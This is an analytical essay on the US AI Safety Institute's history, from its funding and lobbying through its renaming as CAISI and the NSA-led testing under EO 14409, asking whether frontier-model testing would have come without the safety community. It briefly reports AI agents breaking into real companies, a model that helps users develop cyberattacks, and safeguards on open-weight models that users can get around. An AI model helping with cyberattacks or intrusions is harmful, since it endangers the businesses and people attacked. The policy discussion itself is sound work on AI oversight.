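The House Science Committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Two and a half years earlier, Obernolte had signed the letter that questioned the quality of AI safety research. His bill would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

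Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient" for everything the bill would require. He proposed raising it to $100 million a year and removing a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire, then withdrew both amendments. He conceded that nobody yet knew how much money CAISI needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but feared it could endanger the bill. Even if the bill had authorised $100 million, Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

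The institute had bipartisan support, but that support was weak. Members of Congress from both parties repeatedly backed the institute, but none of them made it permanent or secured guaranteed funding for it. This suggests that few members strongly opposed the institute and that few were willing to give up anything else for it.

### Who asked for the money

Safety groups lobbied for the institute's budget, but so did many others. On 23 April 2024, 88 organisations wrote to Senate appropriators in support of an extra $47.7 million for NIST, in a letter published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2024). The list of signatories begins with FAS, the Center for AI Safety, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the software industry group BSA, and Public Knowledge, which campaigns on technology and consumer rights.

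Between 12 and 15 of the 88 signatories belong to the safety community, depending on how one classifies groups such as Encode Justice. They include the Future of Life Institute, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups working on catastrophic AI risk. Far more of the signatories are businesses or business associations, including Amazon, IBM, Mastercard, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir. The American Civil Liberties Union and Public Citizen also signed. Anthropic did not, although it had asked for more money for NIST's AI work a year earlier.

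This alliance was possible because its members could want different things from NIST. A software company may want a common standard so that it doesn't have to satisfy many customers separately, and a civil rights group may want tests for bias. The letter was about "responsible innovation", and its signatories emphasised NIST's experience in measurement and the decay of NIST's buildings.

The alliance also adapted its arguments to a new government. In 2024 the signatories said the $47.7 million would help with "responsible development and deployment". A year later, Public Knowledge (2025) and its allies asked the House for the same amount and stressed preventing misuse by people who threaten public safety and national security.

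The letters came too late to explain the institute's origin, but they weaken the claim that only the safety community cared about it. Signing a letter takes little effort, though, and a company can support a budget request without caring much whether it succeeds. The safety groups probably contributed more than their numbers suggest, since one of them was among the five signatories at the head of the list. How much more depends on who wrote the letter and recruited the other signatories, which is not clear from the published text.

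None of these efforts got NIST the $47.7 million. That failure is only weak evidence that the safety community lacked the power to create an institute nobody else wanted, because persuading a few officials to open an office is much easier than persuading Congress to spend money.

### Two ways to read a small budget

One interpretation is that the institute had little money because few people wanted it. If it depended on a handful of officials, whoever persuaded them may have been decisive. RAND's staff and other people close to the safety community were advising the White House at the time.

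Alternatively, the institute may have been cheap enough to create without the safety community's support. In its budget request for 2025, NIST put the cost of new AI staff at about $173,000 a year each, including benefits. At that rate, ten people would cost less than $2 million, and $10 million would pay for nearly 60 if NIST spent nothing on computing. Raimondo could open an office of that size inside an existing agency without asking Congress for a law. With Harris about to leave for Bletchley, any of several ordinary motives might have been enough reason to do so.

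A small budget is about as likely on either reading, so by itself it does little to help us choose between them. A third possible explanation is the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023, which restricted federal spending. Quantum computing, which nobody feared would cause a catastrophe, also didn't get its requested increase in 2025. The sum for fiscal 2026 is better evidence of weak demand in Congress, because members set a minimum for AI at NIST but none for the institute.

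The funding that officials requested is more informative than the amount they received. Within five months of announcing the institute, the administration had requested more than three times as much new money for AI at NIST as for quantum technology. That request had to pass through the Commerce Department and the White House budget office, so support within the government went beyond a few enthusiasts. But NIST justified the increase by citing the work that EO 14110 had assigned it, so this support may not have been fully independent of the safety community.

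Low cost is the more convincing explanation for an office that wrote guidance, because NIST already had the staff and the mandate. Testing frontier models was also cheap at first, but it needed people whom NIST could not easily hire during a hiring freeze. The small budget made outside help more valuable, since the institute had to rely more on specialists who cared enough about the work to accept a government salary.

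The request for $28 million shows that an administration hostile to Biden's AI policy was willing to pay for testing once the dangers seemed more immediate. If Congress approves the money, that will strengthen the case that security concerns would eventually have produced a testing body, and that the safety community mainly made this happen sooner. Approval will be less useful as evidence about 2023, when those concerns were weaker.

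The Commerce Department's papers from autumn 2023 would be more useful. If they show that the proposal had stalled until someone from the safety community revived it, then few people wanted the institute and outside input mattered a great deal. If officials approved it in a few days as an inexpensive addition to Harris's trip, they needed little persuading. It would also help to know how many other small AI offices the government opened that year without encouragement from people worried about catastrophe.

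## What happened to the institute after the 2025 change of administration

Donald Trump revoked EO 14110, the institute's official reason for existing, on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The law firm Linklaters took this as a sign that he wanted to regulate AI more lightly than Biden had. Trump's officials were free to stop the government's testing of frontier models, and would have had little reason to continue it if only Biden's staff and the safety community had wanted it.

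Trump's second administration continued the institute's testing and in 2026 ordered a second testing process of its own. Its leaders had little sympathy for the safety community, so these decisions are some evidence about whether the United States would have created the institute without that community. The evidence is limited because the administration only had to keep an existing institute, which is easier than founding one.

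### The change to CAISI

The institute's prospects looked poor at first. It had no part in an international AI summit in Paris early in 2025 and had been bracing for changes since the inauguration, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). But one of Axios' sources had seen an early draft of a press release that gave the institute largely the same responsibilities as before, including work with other countries. Officials seem to have agreed on this work before they agreed on the name. The planned name still contained the word "safety", but on 3 June, five days after the article, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead.

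At an awards ceremony on 27 May, Lutnick had already said he wanted a place that could answer the questions "Has someone checked out this model? Is this a safe model?", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He added that the government would not regulate the models. This is close to what Raimondo's institute had been doing, though Lutnick was talking about an office he already had and may just have been explaining why he was keeping it.

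CAISI kept the core of the institute's work under its new mandate, which was summarised by SSTI, a non-profit that promotes economic growth through technology. CAISI would write guidelines with the rest of NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of AI abilities that could threaten national security. It would also develop tests with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies. NIST still publishes nearly the same text as SSTI's summary.

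Lutnick's department also gave CAISI new priorities. It was to be the industry's main point of contact in the government, compare American models with those of adversaries, and look for back doors in foreign models. It was also to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. The list doesn't include the 2023 task of developing standards for authenticating AI-generated content, or the earlier interest in whether AI systems could carry out AI development. CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", a phrase that seems designed to exclude the safety community's more speculative fears.

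These choices help separate the community's concerns from those that other officials shared. The administration dropped the word "safety" and the danger most closely associated with the community, but kept the tests for hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons. We would expect roughly this if the community had affected the institute's form and security officials would have wanted the rest anyway.

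The decision to keep CAISI is weaker evidence than the choice of what to keep. MacKenzie thought its core mission had continued because lawmakers, industry groups and the public supported it. But CAISI cost no more than $10 million a year, and closing it would have annoyed companies that found it useful, so even an administration indifferent to testing might have kept it.

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, gave CAISI more work. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides by two NIST staff, quotes a task on preparing for AI failures that could disrupt critical services. NIST, including CAISI, was to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that their standards and response plans would cover such failures. By late 2026, according to NIST, CAISI had published practices for handling incidents that occur while developers are training and evaluating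 models. Safety researchers had worried about accidents at that stage for years, but the Plan's stated concern was infrastructure, a concern that any official responsible for hospitals or power stations could have shared.

### What CAISI tested

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, the Miami Herald reported. Some covered models that companies had not yet released, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the federal government. The public saw few of the results, and the best-known reports were about Chinese models.

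CAISI published a report on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, and another on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, praised this work in a letter to two White House officials (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He valued the reports because they showed how Chinese models compared with American ones and warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's products.

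NIST's later report, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), describes such a test of a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. CAISI finished its tests within about three weeks and judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at release.

CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with earlier American models. GLM-5.2 was similar in general ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months before it. In hacking, it roughly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, a gap of only about four months. GLM-5.2 would help a user develop cyberattacks, and it refused fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison. It resisted jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, but this offers limited protection because people who run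 the model themselves can get around its safeguards.

Competition with China thus gave the administration a reason to test models that was unrelated to fears of an AI catastrophe. But it was a reason to test Chinese models, and CAISI could download GLM-5.2 like anyone else, so it needed no agreement with Z.ai or access before release. A government that cared only about China could have built a laboratory to study Chinese models without involving American companies.

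Federal purchasing was another ordinary motive, as it had been for the Technology Modernization Fund in 2024. CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, evaluate AI systems during procurement.

### Mythos and the new agreements

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as excelling at finding security flaws in software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, access to the model to secure their own systems, but did not release it to the public. The Miami Herald linked the government's growing interest in AI security partly to this announcement.

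CAISI announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, a day after reports that the White House was considering closer oversight of new models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from an approach that had put rapid innovation first. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in 2024, which had since been renegotiated to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan.

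These agreements let government evaluators test models before and after release. ExecutiveGov reports that developers often supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses to answer a question about a pathogen may still be able to answer it, and removing the refusals lets evaluators measure what the model could do for someone who found a way around them.

Google had not signed an agreement under Biden, so Trump's officials secured access that their predecessors had not. Mythos may not have prompted the new agreements. Three large companies and a government department rarely finish an agreement in a month, so the talks could have begun well before April. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

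### A testing process led by the National Security Agency

On 2 June Trump signed EO 14409, which is better evidence of what his administration wanted because it contained a new request. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), opens with an attack on the "bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on AI developers. Most of it is about cybersecurity. For instance, the Treasury was to form a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

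Section 3 deals with testing. Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for the hacking ability of AI models. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models meet the threshold after consulting other officials.

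The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A participating company can ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The government and the company choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defences before attackers have a comparable one. The order rules out any reading of this section that would require a licence or approval for new models.

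Officials had considered going further. Tech Policy Press reported that some had publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days with each model, while some people in the industry wanted only 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The draft did not list the Commerce Secretary among the officials to consult. The final order includes the secretary, acting through the director of NIST, but does not name CAISI.

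| | The institute in 2024 | CAISI's mandate from June 2025 | The process under EO 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | NIST | NIST | The NSA, CISA and the Treasury |
| Dangers | Hacking, biology, automated AI development | Hacking, biology, chemical weapons, flaws in foreign models | Hacking |
| Access to new models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary, for up to 30 days |
| Secrecy | Published its main results | Unclassified tests | Classified benchmarks |

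Critics doubted that the chosen agencies could do the work. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, argued that cuts had already wiped out decades of cybersecurity expertise and that the Treasury lacked the knowledge to lead a government-wide AI effort. In October, Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, objected that the NSA's director would both set the standard and judge models against it. It called for federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to act as outside assessors, and for NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

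The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary AI testing framework was finished. It did not release the document, the measures testers would use or the date companies would start taking part (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials had finished the framework a few weeks after AI agents broke into real companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

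The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then Protect Democracy, a non-profit, was suing federal agencies for information about it (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The two sides reached an agreement later that month. But the White House's cyber office refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

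This secrecy limits what we can infer. Trump ordered a testing process and his staff designed one on time, but there is no public record of how many models the NSA has tested, or how thoroughly. A government that wanted to appear concerned without delaying any company could have issued the same order and announcement.

### Fewer reports and a new name

CAISI lost some of its independence during the same months. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told it to pause its public reports on models while they put EO 14409 into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* repeated this and described a fight inside the White House over who should review powerful models and how much the public should learn. In his letter two weeks later, Senator Budd accepted that the NSA should be involved but asked the White House to let CAISI continue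 its work and publish it where possible.

The pause was not complete, at least at first. CAISI released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, more than five weeks after the Journal's report, and published the joint assessment with Britain of Kimi K3 the same month. Both models are Chinese. Officials may have been happy to publicise the weaknesses of foreign models while keeping findings about American ones private.

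By 8 November, ABC News was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others hoped a closer connection to Trump would bring the centre more prominence and money. The centre has continued to issue guidance. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on its draft advice about measuring "uplift", the extra help an AI system gives someone attempting a task.

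*Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reports that at a White House lunch on 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and technology executives agreed to a voluntary framework for regulating themselves. The administration has not explained how it will check that the companies keep their promises. Under the order, NIST's CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) within a month.

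The later change from "AI" to "super intelligence" is no sign of safety researchers' influence, although they have long written about superintelligence. According to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026), the government now applies the term to all AI, and some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate. The centre's mandate hardly changed except that "SI" replaced "AI". The 2025 renaming is more informative, because officials chose that name for this particular office and removed "safety" from it.

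### The argument that testing would have come by 2026 anyway

An administration that disliked Biden's AI policy, distrusted regulation and owed the safety community nothing still wanted the government to assess frontier models once they became good at hacking. This suggests that if the institute had never existed, the same administration would have faced the same danger and probably responded in a similar way. On this argument, the community's input in 2023 led the government to start testing earlier, but it would have started in about 2026 anyway.

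The dates give a rough estimate of the delay. The White House finished its framework two years and nine months after Raimondo's announcement, close to the maximum of 2.9 years calculated earlier. That calculation allowed six months between a shock and a working body. Officials took about four months to get from Mythos to a finished framework, although designing a framework is only part of building a body that can use it.

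In the meantime the institute and CAISI had conducted dozens of evaluations, learned how to test unreleased models and reached agreements with five leading developers. If the argument is right, much of that work would not have happened before 2026.

Bayes' rule shows how far the evidence should move us. Suppose someone starts with even odds on whether the government would have wanted such tests by 2026 without the safety community. They think an unsympathetic administration would order tests with probability 0.8 if the demand was independent of the community, and 0.3 if it was not. With these invented figures, the evidence raises the probability that the demand was independent from 50% to 73%.

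The figure of 0.3 is the easiest to dispute, because Trump's officials were working in a government, and buying from an industry, that the AI safety community had already influenced. That influence may have made them likely to order tests even without any independent demand. Raising the figure to 0.5 to account for this increases the probability only to 62%.

### Inherited staff, agreements and methods

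In January 2025 the new administration inherited an office with trained staff, access agreements with two leading developers, a British partner and published methods. Once a government has these things, running a new test takes little extra work, and its officials may come to rely on the results. A government with none of them might have responded to Mythos only by asking Anthropic for a briefing.

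Some of CAISI's recent work goes back to the institute's early days. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 questions that measures how much a model helps with chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses. It was the first benchmark from a partnership that Scale and the institute announced in February 2025. Max Fenkell, who runs government relations at Scale, told FedScoop that the idea came from the company's contact with the institute when it was first set up, under Biden.

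The best reply to this objection is that the White House gave the main job in EO 14409 to a new process built around the NSA, CISA and the Treasury, rather than to CAISI, the office Trump had inherited. Its May draft had not required anyone to consult the Commerce Department. If habit alone had kept testing alive, the White House would probably have sent CAISI more models. The demand seems to have come from people who were thinking about cyberattacks, whatever they thought of CAISI. Even in the inherited partnership with Scale, the government chose chemistry when the company asked which area of national security should come first.

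The reply is more convincing about whether testing would have begun than about when. The NSA, which now leads the testing, had also learned from the institute, because its specialists helped the institute test o1 in 2024. Companies had spent two years getting used to the idea of government staff examining an unreleased model. Without the institute, officials in the summer of 2026 would have had to negotiate the terms of access from scratch, and some companies might have refused. A delay of another six months or a year seems quite possible.

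### A warning that came from Anthropic

Another objection is that the safety community may have partly caused the shock that supposedly shows independent demand. Anthropic, with its safety-minded founders, publicly warned about Mythos and withheld it. A company with different founders might have sold the same model without a warning, and the White House might have learned what the model could do much later.

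The definition used here leaves out company staff, so strictly the objection fails, but a definition can't prove that Anthropic's motives were unimportant.

A more convincing answer is that companies without such founders were also developing models that could hack. By CAISI's measurements, GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of an American model released about four months earlier. If that gap held for Mythos, a Chinese company would have had a comparable model by about August 2026, and might have let anyone download it. This forecast relies on only one comparison, and Mythos may have been unusually far ahead. Chinese developers may also learn from American models, in which case they too would have progressed more slowly without Anthropic.

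The break-ins of summer 2026 suggest a similar date, because officials would have had trouble ignoring AI agents that entered the computers of real businesses, even if no company had issued a warning. The break-ins came about three months after the Mythos announcement, so Anthropic's decision to speak up may have raised the alarm only a few months sooner.

The administration was hostile to Anthropic, and Transformer partly blames that hostility for the removal of Collin Burns. Hostile officials had little reason to trust the company's claims about its own product, so they probably acted because others, such as the companies in Project Glasswing or the government's own specialists, told them the danger was real. They may instead have wanted more control over a company they disliked, which would make EO 14409 weaker evidence of concern about hacking. But they invited every frontier developer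 to take part and made participation voluntary, so the order would have been a poor way to control Anthropic.

### What a body founded in 2026 would have looked like

Even if later demand would have led the government to test frontier models anyway, the body doing the testing might not have resembled the institute. If founded in 2026, it might have sat inside a security agency, kept its methods secret and published little, in which case few people would have called it an AI safety institute.

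This objection is largely right. When Trump's officials designed a testing process themselves, they made the benchmarks classified, had the NSA's director decide which models to cover, and refused to release the framework. They also reduced what CAISI could publish. There is little sign that an administration starting from nothing in 2026 would have chosen a civilian measurement agency that published its findings.

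Without CAISI, other people might still have demanded openness, but they would have had to imagine a public alternative to the NSA and then persuade the White House to create it during an alarm about cyberattacks. Those who spoke up in practice were defending an office they already knew. Budd, a Republican, asked for CAISI's research to be public. Members of Congress asked in August why the reports had stopped, and OpenAI urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News. Companies that want to show customers an independent test also have a use for a body that publishes.

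The difference in form therefore seems real, but the safety community can claim only part of the credit. NIST worked in public long before the community took an interest in it, and Raimondo had her own reasons to put the institute in her department. Some of the community's proposals would have led to a more secretive or more powerful body. But the community may have helped to get the institute started in 2023, when AI still looked mainly like a civilian technology and a standards agency was a natural choice. By 2026 officials also saw AI as a weapon, and the security agencies had a stronger claim to such an institute.

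A late start would also have affected which dangers the government tested for. EO 14409 calls for tests of hacking because hacking was the immediate concern. CAISSI's mandate still includes biological and chemical weapons because it inherited them from an institute whose priorities were set before any single incident could dominate them. If testing had begun as a response to Mythos, an official who wanted to know whether a model could help somebody make a virus would have had to persuade others to add that test.
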